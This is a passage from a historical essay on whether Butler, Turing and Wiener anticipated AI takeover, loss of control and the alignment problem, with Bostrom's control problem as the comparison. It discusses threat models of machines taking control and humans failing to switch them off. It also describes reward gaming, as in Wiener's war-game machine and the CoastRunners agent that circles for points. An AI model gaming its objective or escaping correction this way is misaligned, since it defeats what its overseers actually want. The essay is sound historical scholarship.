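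Their evidence explains why ACM chose a name, but it doesn't show whether Turing deserved the honour. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, is the better source on that question. He wrote *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (2014) after Turing's centenary. Moshe Vardi, the editor of ACM's magazine, had already worried in *Who Begat Computing?* (2013) that the centenary celebrations had become hagiography.

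Haigh compared Turing's 1936 paper with von Neumann's "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" of 1945, an unfinished typescript about a planned machine. Historians agree that the "First Draft" inspired the first wave of modern computers. Haigh found that Turing's paper is a thought experiment about the limits of mathematical proof. Turing's imaginary machine reads from a tape and has no memory with numbered locations, whereas von Neumann's design depends on one. People who credit Turing with the computer nevertheless tend to treat the "First Draft" as an application of his paper.

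The comparison most weakens the claim that von Neumann took from Turing the idea of a program that can rewrite itself, which is possible because the machine stores instructions and data in the same way. Turing showed that one machine could imitate another, but he never described a machine that altered its own instructions. Von Neumann let the machine change the addresses inside its instructions but expressly forbade it to overwrite the operations.

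The philosopher Jack Copeland had made the opposite case in a 2013 HuffPost article, *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing*. He granted that von Neumann wrote the first paper on how to put the design into electronic form, but held that the fundamental conception was Turing's. Haigh objected to some of Copeland's evidence. The claim that Turing wanted to build a real computer as early as 1936 rests on what one of his former lecturers remembered long after such machines had been built, when anyone would have found it natural to see a computer in the 1936 paper.

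Haigh concluded that if Turing had never written his paper, nothing in the 1945 report would have been different, except possibly a notation. This is a judgement, and it is less certain than his findings about the two texts, because he accepts that von Neumann knew the paper and nobody can test what would have happened without it. But Charles Babbage had already conceived of a machine that does different jobs when given different instructions in the nineteenth century, and von Neumann knew of working machines that took their instructions from tape and owed nothing to Turing.

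Haigh wrote that a discipline, unlike a house, gets its foundations after it is built. In the 1950s, computer scientists who needed a body of theory took Turing's paper from mathematical logic and made it a foundation of their new field. It has remained one ever since, although Turing didn't write it for that purpose. His paper influenced theorists in the 1950s far more than it had influenced the engineers of the 1940s. In *Difficulties of Writing About Turing's Legacy*, Daylight concludes from cases like this one that before making a general claim about Turing's legacy, a historian should find several specific people for whom it holds.

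Haigh dates ACM's decision to name its award after Turing to 1965. Bullynck and his co-authors quote council records that show only a proposal for a lecture that year, and von Neumann's name was still a possibility for the award in August 1966. The error is small, but it shows that even a careful historian can date a founding moment earlier than the documents support.

### The end of the world before extinction

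Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argued in *X-Risk* (2020) that concern about human extinction is a thoroughly modern idea, not "a secular reprise of religious prophecies". His argument counts against treating prophecies of the end of the world as predecessors of the early figures in AI safety. He had told Hear This Idea, in *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, that he could find hundreds of books on the history of apocalypse but none on the history of human extinction.

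Judgement Day and human extinction both involve the end of humanity as people know it. Believers in Judgement Day expect the end to bring justice and make sense of what came before. Extinction would do neither, because the universe doesn't run according to human values and would continue with nobody left to value anything. Repenting is a sensible response to a coming judgement, but it wouldn't help against extinction, which people would have to prevent.

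Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, explains why the second idea was hard to reach. Many earlier thinkers accepted the principle of plenitude, which holds that every genuine possibility is realised sooner or later. They would therefore expect a vanished species to return eventually. People came to the idea of extinction only after geologists had found evidence of catastrophes in the Earth's past, demography had led people to see humanity as one vulnerable species, and they could use probability theory to assess remote dangers. In the Futures Podcast interview *Humanity's Uncertain Future w/ Thomas Moynihan*, he said people had worried about natural extinction since about 1750, and about causing their own since around 1900, with only a few earlier instances.

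This is a reason to be cautious about Muehlhauser's use of "existential risk" in his heading for Butler's 1863 piece. If Moynihan's dates are right, fear of self-inflicted extinction was rare at the time. Butler may be an exception, but a reader would have to find extinction in what he wrote, not just some other disaster. The distinction also counts against sceptics who find religion in modern fears, as Martin Rees did with his comparison to the Rapture, because a shared sense of an approaching end is weak evidence that two beliefs are the same.

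Moynihan's *X-Risk*, however, follows one concept over time, which Skinner concluded was a mistake even to attempt. It avoids false precursors because Moynihan first defines the modern idea precisely and then excludes texts that lack an essential part of it. So historians can guard against anachronism without giving up the history of ideas, if they define the idea strictly enough to rule some texts out.

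### Arguments older than their names

Quentin Skinner claimed that philosophy has no perennial problems, only individual answers to individual questions. *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, a critique of the essays he revised and collected in 2002, treats this as still the most arresting part of his position. If he were right without exception, nobody before the 2010s could have said anything about the problems of AI safety, because those problems would belong to the people who pose them now.

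A case from economics makes that hard to believe. In 1833 William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford professor, asked why cattle on common land were so stunted. He reasoned that a man who puts another cow in his own field bears the whole loss of grass, but on a common he shares that loss with everyone and keeps the cow. Each herdsman therefore adds too many. Garrett Hardin named this problem the "tragedy of the commons" in 1968 and credited Lloyd, who had already stated both the premises and the conclusion.

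Lloyd was lecturing on population, and used the common to explain why poor families might have more children than the country could feed. People now apply his argument to fisheries and the climate. He should still be credited with stating the argument, but it would be anachronistic to say that he warned of overfishing.

Arguments about future machines are often conditional on machines gaining certain abilities. An author can state such an argument in full before any such machine exists, and a reader can check each step. Skinner himself left some room for this when he wrote that people can learn from Plato only if Plato's answer seems applicable to their own culture and period. Cade's premises, for instance, weren't peculiar to 1966.

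Skinner's complaint about the word "anticipation" is also too strong. He called it meaningless to say that Locke anticipated the later philosopher George Berkeley, because Locke can hardly have intended to. But few people who use the word are talking about intentions, and a statement can resemble a later one without its author having planned it. Merton's scale grades only resemblance, so the complaint doesn't apply to it as long as nobody reads a grade as a claim about what the author had in mind.

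Several historians of science have defended a limited use of present concepts. Nick Jardine argued in 2000 that later terms may help explain what happened to people in the past, but that it is an abuse of anachronism to credit those people with deeds that depended on practices they did not have. On this view, a historian may write that a bacterium caused the plague of 1348, but not that a physician of 1348 was fighting bacteria.

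Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in 2009 that judging Antoine Lavoisier consistently by present standards would be harder on him than historians of chemistry tend to be. They usually side with him against believers in phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off. But Lavoisier also thought that all acids contain oxygen and that heat is a weightless fluid, and modern chemists reject both ideas. Chang concluded that historians who simply celebrate him are taking the winner's side. In 2016 the French historian Laurent Loison distinguished several practices called presentism. He defended a critical form, in which historians use present science to guide their questions and use history in turn to show how much of present science is accidental.

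Skinner conceded that nobody can study an old text without bringing some present expectations to it. *Sins of A Historian*, a dissertation that counts thirteen kinds of anachronism in his 1969 essay, accepts this but argues that some kinds can still be avoided. For example, a historian of AI safety can't help knowing what "alignment" means, but can avoid writing that Wiener was working on it.

The objection therefore rules out credit that depends on what the modern reader has added. If a historian has to connect remarks that the author never connected, or supply the general claim that a novel's plot is supposed to illustrate, the resulting doctrine is the historian's. The objection also rules out praise or blame that assumes an author was trying to reach the modern position. "Founder" can still describe what later people made of someone's work, but using it that way requires evidence about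 those later people.

The charge of anachronism does not affect credit for coining a word, which depends only on the word and a date. Nor does it affect credit for an argument whose premises and conclusion are in the text, even if they have since acquired other names or the author stated the argument as a joke. Credit for a warning requires more evidence than the argument itself. Someone who says that Butler or Turing warned humanity about machines has to show that the author expected readers to take the danger seriously.

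## Did Butler and Turing mean that machines would take control?

Butler's intentions are easier to judge than Turing's, because Butler explained several times over thirty years what he had meant by his writing on machines. Turing left no such explanation, and the evidence about him is mostly a handful of remarks from 1947 to 1951, many of which were at least partly jokes.

### A letter about steam engines

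*The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* on 13 June 1863 as a letter to the editor. Butler signed it "Cellarius", a Latin version of his surname. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had come out less than four years earlier, and the letter applied its reasoning to machines.

Cellarius treated the lever as the common ancestor of all machines and said that its descendants were improving much faster than any animal or plant. Usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does for living things. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Cellarius thought this power would be to machines "what intellect has been to the human race". He concluded that, in the course of ages, people would find themselves the inferior race.

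Cellarius expected the machines to be kind masters. They would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so they would look after people as people look after horses and dogs. He thought people would probably be better off than before. He still called for immediate "war to the death" against every machine, and added that anyone who said this was impossible only proved that people's servitude had already begun.

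That last step brings Butler close to the modern idea of losing control. In his letter, people lose their power over machines by coming to depend on them, until they can no longer get rid of them. This happens even though the machines do not rebel and need not be hostile.

The letter is also full of jokes. In a footnote, Cellarius identifies the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ, left over from when pipes stood on tables. He regrets that courtship and marriage between steam engines still seem very remote. He never explains why people should fight to the death against rulers who would improve their lives, which is odd if he was serious.

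### The machine chapters of *Erewhon*

Butler recalled in a 1901 preface that he enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865, and again for his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator finds a country whose people long ago destroyed most of their machines, and he translates the treatise that persuaded them. Readers therefore get the argument from an invented author, through an invented translator who admits that he could not follow parts of it. In *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, Allen (2023) calls the novel "widely rated among the best English satires".

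The treatise, *The Book of the Machines* (Standard Ebooks edition), contains a better argument than the letter. Its writer fears the speed at which machines are changing, not any existing machine, and he wants people to stop the process "while we can still check it". He rejects the suggestion that people's moral influence would keep machines in order, because he thinks it will never be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

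He also explains why people could not simply stop. In *The Machines*, the concluding chapter in the Standard Ebooks text, he points out that the population has grown because of steam power, so giving up steam suddenly would be like doubling the population without adding any food. Every year of delay makes the choice more painful. The alternative, he warns, is for machines to supersede people gradually, until people rank no higher beside machines than animals now rank beside people.

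Butler made one large change between the letter and the novel. In 1863 Cellarius himself predicted that the machines would be kind. In the novel, the treatise's author attributes this prediction to his opponents, along with the argument that people shouldn't worry about something ten thousand years away. The opponents add that bondage will arrive too gradually to shock anyone, "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches". Without showing that they are wrong about the machines, the treatise's author replies that he could not bear the thought of people ever being surpassed, just as he would lose all self-respect if he believed that even one of his ancestors had not been human.

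This is probably a joke at his expense. Butler greatly admired Darwin and believed that everyone has non-human ancestors, yet he gave the treatise's final appeal to a man whose feelings depend on a mistake about biology.

The Erewhonians then agree to destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that number after arguing for several years about whether to spare a mangle popular with washerwomen. Civil wars follow and nearly ruin the country.

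### What Butler said he meant

Some reviewers took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler was alarmed and wrote to Darwin to deny it. In the letter (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project), he called the idea that machines would supplant the human race an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first developed it for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and had put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can defend an absurd proposition by departing from strict scientific method.

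Samuel Butler's target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by Joseph Butler, an English bishop who had defended Christianity by arguing that nature presents the same kinds of difficulty as scripture. Samuel Butler told Darwin that he hid this aim because the novel already contained as much unorthodox opinion as he dared to print, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and the chapters were more amusing without one.

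The public version came that summer in the *Preface to Second Edition*, which Standard Ebooks reproduces. Butler denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and said he was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book he was targeting with this example of the "specious misuse of analogy", but he still did not name it. He had already told Darwin, in *From Samuel Butler 30 May 1872*, that the new preface set the matter straight and that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

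Butler had a motive to placate Darwin, whom he visited eight days after sending the first letter. But he could have defended himself equally well by saying he believed machines would take over, since he would then have been applying Darwin's theory seriously. Instead he called the idea absurd, which made it harder to explain why he had attached it to Darwin's theory.

Butler gave a fuller account in 1880 in *Unconscious Memory*, available from Project Gutenberg. By then he had turned against Darwin, and much of the book is an attack on him, so Butler no longer had any reason to please him. He recalled that he had begun by seriously asking whether, if a living thing is only a very complicated machine, a sufficiently complicated machine might count as alive. He concluded that machines could become living things, and he wrote the letter of 1863. He found "plenty of amusement" in the idea but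 soon left it for another, that machines are limbs which people make and carry outside their bodies. He wrote that he had believed the second view more than the first, though he admitted that he could not remember exactly what he had believed in 1863.

The limbs view also appears in *Erewhon*. A rival author replies to the treatise that a spade extends the forearm, and that a train is a foot which five hundred people can own at once. On this view machines are not a separate race that could take over. The rival author loses the argument, but Butler wrote in 1880 that he had thought this the best way of looking at machines while he was writing the novel. He had given it only a couple of pages because the other view was more amusing.

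Butler remembered publishing the limbs view in *The Press* within days or weeks of the first letter, but he had lost his copy. Primrose (1960), in *Buller Ami Mesopotamia*, asked the newspaper to look for it, and the editor pointed to a letter of 15 September 1863 headed "From Our Mad Correspondent", which the scholar Joseph Jones thought Butler had probably written. Another candidate is "Lucubratio Ebria", an article of July 1865 that does treat machines as limbs. Neither date fits Butler's memory well, which is a reason to be careful with his other recollections of the 1860s.

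His statements agree on the main point, however. Butler was serious in asking whether living things and machines differ in kind, but he did not believe that machines would rule. By his own account he was not warning anyone, although TechSpot headlined an item in its *Takeover articles* "In 1863, one man warned us about AI". A LessWrong post, *The Book of Machines*, is more careful. It recommends the chapters for understanding people's relationship with machines and mentions the absurdities and ironies that Butler found in his own culture.

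### Turing before the broadcasts

Turing read *Erewhon* in his youth. His mother remembered that he was particularly fond of it and thought it might have led him to consider building an intelligent machine. Gonçalves (2023) quotes her in *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's humour, and finds the same line of thought in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951.

In a February 1947 lecture, Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the new computers might take over the work of the experts who programmed them. He suspected that some of these experts would protect their jobs by surrounding that work with mystery.

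The next year, in *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he discussed five objections to the possibility of machine intelligence. One was people's unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. He thought intellectuals felt this as much as anyone, and had more to lose. Another was the religious belief that building such machines would be "Promethean irreverence", after the Greek god who stole fire for mankind. He called both objections "purely emotional" and said they did not need refuting.

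Turing was objecting to the inference that intelligent machines are impossible because they would be disagreeable, not calling the fear of them foolish. He noted that everyone who thought such machines possible agreed that their arrival would be very disagreeable, and he did not contradict them. He also compared this possibility with that of another animal species superseding people, which he considered indisputable in theory. The report was not published until 1968, so hardly anyone could have taken it as a warning when he wrote it.

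Turing's first widely read remarks came in June 1949. Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, had argued against the idea of thinking machines in a lecture, saying that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. *The Times* reported the lecture and asked the Manchester computing laboratory for a reply. Turing said he saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field of human intellect "and eventually compete on equal terms". He thought the sonnet comparison a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

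People disagreed at once about how seriously to take Turing. The *British Medical Journal* commented that he probably did not mean the remark about sonnets "to be taken too seriously", but Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to *The Times* urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He warned that people might have to guard themselves against hostile machines, as the Erewhonians did. Trethowan therefore compared Turing's machines with Butler's in print about two years before Turing did so himself. Turing, however, had spoken of machines competing on equal terms and had said nothing about hostility or control.

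Turing returned to the two emotional objections in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper in which he proposed judging a machine by whether it could imitate a person in conversation. He now called them the theological objection and the "heads in the sand" objection. People who hold the second, he wrote, think the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so they hope it cannot happen. They would like to prove that man is necessarily superior to the rest of creation, because then he could not lose "his commanding position". Turing thought this argument too weak to need refuting. He suggested that its supporters needed consolation, and might look for it in the transmigration of souls.

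Turing's joke is at the expense of people who avoid the question. He did not say that man's commanding position was safe, and he listed Butler's machine chapters in the paper's bibliography. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, later said Turing meant the paper less as a contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to persuade philosophers and scientists to take intelligent machines seriously. Gandy's account is secondhand, but it fits the paper and suggests that Turing could joke and still want people to believe him.

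### The two talks of 1951

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast Turing's talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" Towards the end he said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled."

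Turing then compared the machines with the pig and the rat. Either animal could in theory surpass people, he said, but nobody worries about it because people have lived with both for so long without the animals getting much cleverer. If it ever happened, it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium". He called it remote but not astronomically remote, and said it was certainly something that could cause anxiety.

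Both comparisons are funny, but they also support Turing's argument. He said that people do not fear pigs because pigs have not improved, and observed that this reason does not apply to machines. Later in the talk he mentioned the custom of ending with a "grain of comfort", an assurance that machines will never imitate some particularly human trait. He said he could not offer any, because he did not believe that such limits existed.

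Turing also left open whether people could keep the machines subservient. He wrote "even if we could" and gave one method, turning off the power, which Good took up again in 1970. The harm Turing names here is humiliation, which people would suffer even if they kept control.

Turing was bolder in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, where he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines could be built. He expected great opposition to building them, unless religious toleration had improved since Galileo's time. Intellectuals would also object for fear of losing their jobs, but he thought they would probably be wrong, because keeping up with the machines would give them plenty to do. Machine thinking would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should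 have to expect the machines to take control", in the way mentioned in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing's "therefore" skips a large step. He gave reasons to expect machines to become more intelligent than people, but no reason why more intelligent machines would end up in charge. They might not want to be, or people might not let them. He may have meant the reference to *Erewhon* to supply the missing step, since a treatise within the novel explains how people's growing dependence on machines would give the machines power. But in the novel the machines never take control, because the Erewhonians destroy them first. The prediction Turing cited is made by the treatise's fictional author, and Butler had called it absurd.

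Turing gave this talk on *The '51 Society*, a programme that the BBC Home Service produced at its Manchester studio, in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The panel was full of intellectuals, the group Turing was teasing about their jobs. Its regular members included the mathematicians Max Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester, and Peter Hilton, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

Nobody has established the exact date. The programme was named after the year it began and ran for several years, so the name gives only the earliest possible year. Editors and archivists write "c. 1951". It is not certain which of the two talks came first. King's College, Cambridge holds two typescript versions of *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* in one envelope, and another typescript of Turing's talk in a separate folder.

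Sara Turing first printed the text in 1959, in her biography of her son. The journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in 1996, and Copeland included it in *The Essential Turing* in 2004. The 1996 and 2004 versions differ in the sentence about what intellectuals would have left to do. In the 2004 text, they would be busy "trying to understand what the machines were trying to say", which Turing explains as trying to keep their intelligence up to the machines' standard. The 1996 text lacks the words about understanding the machines. Turing's conclusion about control doesn't depend on which version is right.

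### Four readings of Turing

Writers on AI safety usually treat Turing's remarks as a plain warning. Critch and Russell, for example, list his 1951 statement among early warnings. Information Age's *Alan Turing's nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* puts Turing's sentence about machines taking control beside similar fears from his nephew, who doubts that anyone could stop an advanced system by unplugging it. The article leaves out the end of the sentence, where Turing refers to *Erewhon*, so readers don't learn that he was alluding to a satire.

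The best evidence for this reading is Turing's broadcast of 15 May, in which he spoke of a danger, said it could cause anxiety, and refused to comfort his listeners, but did not ask them to do anything about it. A year earlier, he had ended his paper for philosophers by hoping that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and had proposed ways to begin.

In 2004, by contrast, Copeland described the ending of the heretical talk as a "now hackneyed" vision of the future. He found a similar vision in the May broadcast and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff." Gonçalves, who quotes the comment, thinks Copeland was suggesting that people should read the remarks as childish comedy.

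Copeland's comment is weak evidence about what Turing meant. By 2004, decades of films about robot rebellions had made the idea seem silly, but in 1951 it was much fresher, even though Čapek had already put it on stage. Turing's machines also gain power by being better at thinking, without the weapons or hatred of people found in the usual comic-strip plot.

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written about Turing with Copeland, took a position somewhere between these two in 2015. According to Gonçalves, she thought Turing followed Butler in poking fun at the fear of out-of-control AI. She called his response "gentle mockery" but saw something serious in it, because he seemed almost to welcome the possibility that machines would teach the human race a lesson in humility.

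The tone of the May broadcast supports her, since someone who feared for humanity's future would not normally treat humiliation as the main harm. But Turing's jokes are mostly aimed at complacency rather than fear. In 1950 he mocked people who hid from the possibility of thinking machines, and in 1951 he used the pig and the rat to show why one common reason for not worrying would not apply to machines. He did not tell frightened people on either occasion that they had nothing to fear.

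Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic, but thinks that Proudfoot and others have missed the target of the irony. He reads Turing as satirizing "chauvinists of all kinds", above all intellectuals who might give up independent thought to protect their power. Turing suggested in 1948, in 1950 and in the heretical talk that intellectuals rejected intelligent machines because they had the most to lose.

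Gonçalves also argues that Turing believed what he was saying about the machines. He cites the 1950 paper, where Turing described machines that observe the results of their behaviour and modify their own programs as possibilities of the near future, "rather than Utopian dreams". Denis Williams, who knew Turing at Cambridge, remembered that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". So Turing's joke about professors' fear of being replaced doesn't show that he dismissed the possibility.

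This account fits more of the evidence than the others, but Gonçalves takes it further than the evidence supports. He suggests that Turing hoped intelligent machines would help distribute power in society, because individuals, rather than governments or large companies, would own and educate them. He relies partly on Newman's recollection, in a 1955 obituary, that Turing imagined proud owners repeating the funny things their machines had said that morning. This shows that Turing could picture people owning machines, but not that he had a political hope for them. Gonçalves himself says that Turing avoided addressing such issues explicitly and that Turing's clues have to be "collected and connected", which is the kind of reconstruction Skinner warned about.

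The political hope is also hard to reconcile with the end of the heretical talk, where Turing said that the machines themselves would take control. Machines that help ordinary people against the powerful are still under ordinary people's control. Gonçalves may be right that Turing expected the intellectuals to lose their position first, but Turing gave no sign in that talk that anyone else would keep theirs.

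### Predicting, warning and welcoming

The disagreement is partly about whether Turing was predicting that machines would take control, warning about it, or welcoming it. Someone can predict an event without caring whether it happens. Someone who warns about it sees a danger and wants people to prepare for it or prevent it, while someone who welcomes it hopes it will happen.

In Butler's letter, Cellarius predicts that machines will rule, says that people will be better off under them, and calls for war against them. Butler himself held none of these views, since he thought the prediction absurd. He said he wanted the chapters to make people think for themselves, but he did not say he wanted them to think about machines.

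Turing predicted that machines would take control if people built intelligent ones. He introduced this condition for the sake of argument, but he said elsewhere that he believed such machines were possible, and he wrote in his 1950 paper that concealing this belief served no useful purpose. It is therefore fair to conclude that he expected machines to take control at some stage, but not that he expected it soon, since the only time limit he gave for the danger was a thousand years.

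The May broadcast also contains a weak warning, since Turing called the prospect a danger and answered some of his listeners' reasons for ignoring it. But he never said what they should do, and he mentioned only one precaution, turning off the power, while saying that people would feel humbled anyway. The heretical talk doesn't contain even a weak warning. In it, he described the fear of unemployment as probably mistaken, then mentioned the takeover in the same cheerful tone.

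The case that Turing welcomed a takeover is weaker. He welcomed intelligent machines, was trying to bring them about, and enjoyed the thought of them embarrassing people who considered themselves superior. But he could want machines that compete with mathematicians without wanting machines that govern, and he never said that machine rule would be good. Cellarius did, so he is a better example of someone who welcomed it.

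### Control in 1951 and in 2014

Bostrom gave the control problem its name in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how the members of a project that builds a machine much more intelligent than people could make sure that it did not harm their interests. They would have to solve this before the machine became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be able to prevent them from correcting it. He divided the possible methods into those that shape the machine's goals and those that limit what it can do, for example by isolating it or by shutting it down automatically when it shows signs of danger.

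When Turing said that machines would take control, he meant that they would take charge of the world in place of people. Bostrom used "control" for an engineering problem, which is how a particular group of people could keep a particular machine from acting against them. Failing to solve that problem is one way that machines could end up in charge.

Turing's remark about turning off the power belongs to Bostrom's first group of methods. But Turing did not ask whether a more intelligent machine would let anyone turn it off, which is the question that makes the control problem difficult. He relied on intelligence alone and said nothing in these passages about what goals the machines would have. Bostrom's argument depends on goals, since a machine with the right goals would not need to be restrained.

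Turing would certainly have understood the control problem if someone had explained it to him. He had every concept he needed, and he had thought about how to train a machine by reward and punishment. But he could reasonably have replied that he had not been trying to pose the problem, let alone solve it. He deserves credit for saying publicly that machines might end up in control, but not for raising the problem of how to stop them.

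On Merton's scale, Butler gets the higher grade, prediscovery, because his texts twice make the point it requires, that people could not take their power back. Cellarius says that people may already have raised a race of beings which they cannot destroy. The treatise says this could happen because each generation relies on machines more heavily than the last and would suffer more by giving them up. It adds that the loss could be gradual and that people should act before it is too late. In Cellarius's letter, the machines are not even hostile. Although Butler did not believe this argument, it is equivalent in substance to the modern idea of losing control over decades.

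A stricter reader might call Butler's account an anticipation. His machines improve because people choose the most useful ones, and nobody sets out to build a mind. The Erewhonians also succeed in destroying their machines, although the attempt nearly ruins them, so they had not lost control. On any reading, Butler at most anticipates the control problem itself, because his characters' only solution is to have no advanced machines, and they never consider how to live safely with them.

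Turing's statements are an anticipation of loss of control. He wrote about digital computers that learn, which resemble modern AI much more closely than Butler's steam engines do, and he gave reasons why they would surpass people. But he did not say in his own words that people would be unable to regain control, or explain how they would lose it. A reader who counts his reference to *Erewhon* as part of his argument could give him a higher grade, but that grade would depend on Butler's reasoning.

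## Did Wiener state the alignment problem?

Wiener stated about half of the alignment problem. He explained how a machine could carry out its instructions and still ruin the people who gave them, and unlike Butler, he believed what he wrote. He never described the other half, in which a machine trained towards one goal learns to pursue a different one.

Writers on AI safety who cite Wiener usually cite *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), an article of less than four pages that he adapted for the journal *Science* from his Chicago lecture of December 1959. Its argument has several steps, but most people who quote it include only the last.

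### From checkers to the monkey's paw

Wiener began with a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine cannot be original because it can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this gave people false comfort, because they went on to assume they could interrupt a machine and change its course whenever they liked. Wiener answered that people may be able to understand any machine they build, but perhaps only long after it has finished its task. His example was a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. A machine could therefore escape human correction by being faster than people, even if it were no more intelligent.

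Wiener then turned to programs that learn. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by a weighted sum of features of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move. The programmer fixes the weights. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, calculates which weights would have gone best with winning, and uses them in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers. He concluded that they escaped the "completely effective control" of their makers.

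Wiener described losing to a machine at checkers in dramatic terms. His narrower point was that programmers who have not chosen the weights themselves may not understand why the machine makes a move, and so may not foresee what it will do when more than a game is at stake.

Wiener also thought people might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. Programmers would have to train it on a war game, which needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, Wiener wrote, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything else, including national survival.

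This is the most modern passage in the paper. It describes a machine that learns from simulated experience, a score that stands in for what people want, and a policy that scores well by giving up something the score leaves out. Something similar has since happened on a small scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI system that researchers trained to get a high score in CoastRunners, a racing game. The system went in circles, scoring well, and never finished the race.

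Turing had mentioned turning off the power in 1951, and Wiener explained why people might not switch off a dangerous machine in time, even if it did nothing to stop them. He compared people to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. People could have a working off switch and not know until too late that they needed to use it. If someone programmed a bottle factory for maximum production, it could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

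Wiener also drew on stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. The wish has come true exactly as he worded it. The father did not say that he wanted his son to stay alive, because he would never have had to explain that to a person.

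### The condition in the famous sentence

The next sentence, the one people quote, is conditional. Wiener considered a machine that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started it, because it acts so fast and irrevocably that they lack the information to step in before it finishes. If people use such a machine, he wrote, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it."

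Some writers shorten this sentence. Gabriel keeps the condition that we cannot interfere with the machine but cuts the reason we can't, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) drops the condition. Without it, the advice applies to every machine. Wiener's version does not cover a delivery robot that heads to the wrong address, as long as its owner can see the mistake and call it back. Alignment in the modern sense does cover that robot. Russell wrote in a 2014 comment, quoted on the website of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that people would need to solve the problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems".

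The condition also differs from Omohundro's and Bostrom's explanations of why people might fail to correct a machine. Wiener's machine finishes before anyone understands what it is doing, but it has no reason to stop people from switching it off. Slowing it down would therefore solve Wiener's problem but not Bostrom's.

Still, people who drop the condition about speed may not be misrepresenting Wiener much. The bottle factory takes months to ruin its owner, who could have discovered the problem sooner by checking the warehouse. Just before the famous sentence, Wiener also made a broader claim without any condition about speed. He said that when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose with incomplete communication about it, the results will be unsatisfactory. That claim is a better one to quote when crediting him with the general problem.

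### What he wrote before and after

Wiener had been making the point for more than ten years. His line about an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty comes from a 1949 essay that was not published at the time. John Markoff described the essay in a New York Times article, which BeyondTHC reposted. In it, Wiener wrote that machines would do what people asked them to do and not what people ought to have asked. He added that every degree of independence people gave to a learning machine was "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes".

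In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener also used the story of the monkey's paw. He warned that a machine that cannot learn will take its orders literally, while one that can learn need not make the decisions people would have made, or even ones they would accept. He thought that people remained responsible for a decision after handing it to either kind of machine.

Wiener's last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), discusses machines and religion and contains perhaps his clearest statement of the problem. He wrote that a goal-seeking mechanism "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless people design it to do so. He thought designers would have to foresee every step of the process, rather than looking only some way ahead and dealing with difficulties as they arose. He was arguing against people who expected automation to spare them from thinking. The Marginalian (2019) quotes his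 warning that the future would be "not a comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on people.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had impressed Wiener, published his reply in *Science* in September 1960. He used Wiener's title and added "A Refutation". He defended the belief Wiener had attributed to the man in the street, and pointed out that scientists working on computing machines had held it since Babbage.

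Samuel argued that a machine's apparent conclusions are only the logical consequences of its program and data, and that its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or follow from them by the programmer's rules. He thought this would hold even if a machine changed its own rules or designed a better machine, because someone would first have had to tell it how.

Most of Samuel's reply could be true without affecting Wiener's argument. The owner of the bottle factory ordered as many bottles as possible, and he was ruined because the machine carried out the instruction he had put into it. A machine can also surprise its programmer without having a will of its own, as Samuel knew from losing to his own program. His reply works better against Wiener's remark that Butler's catastrophe was coming nearer, since Wiener, like Turing, did not explain how a more capable machine would come to rule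 anyone.

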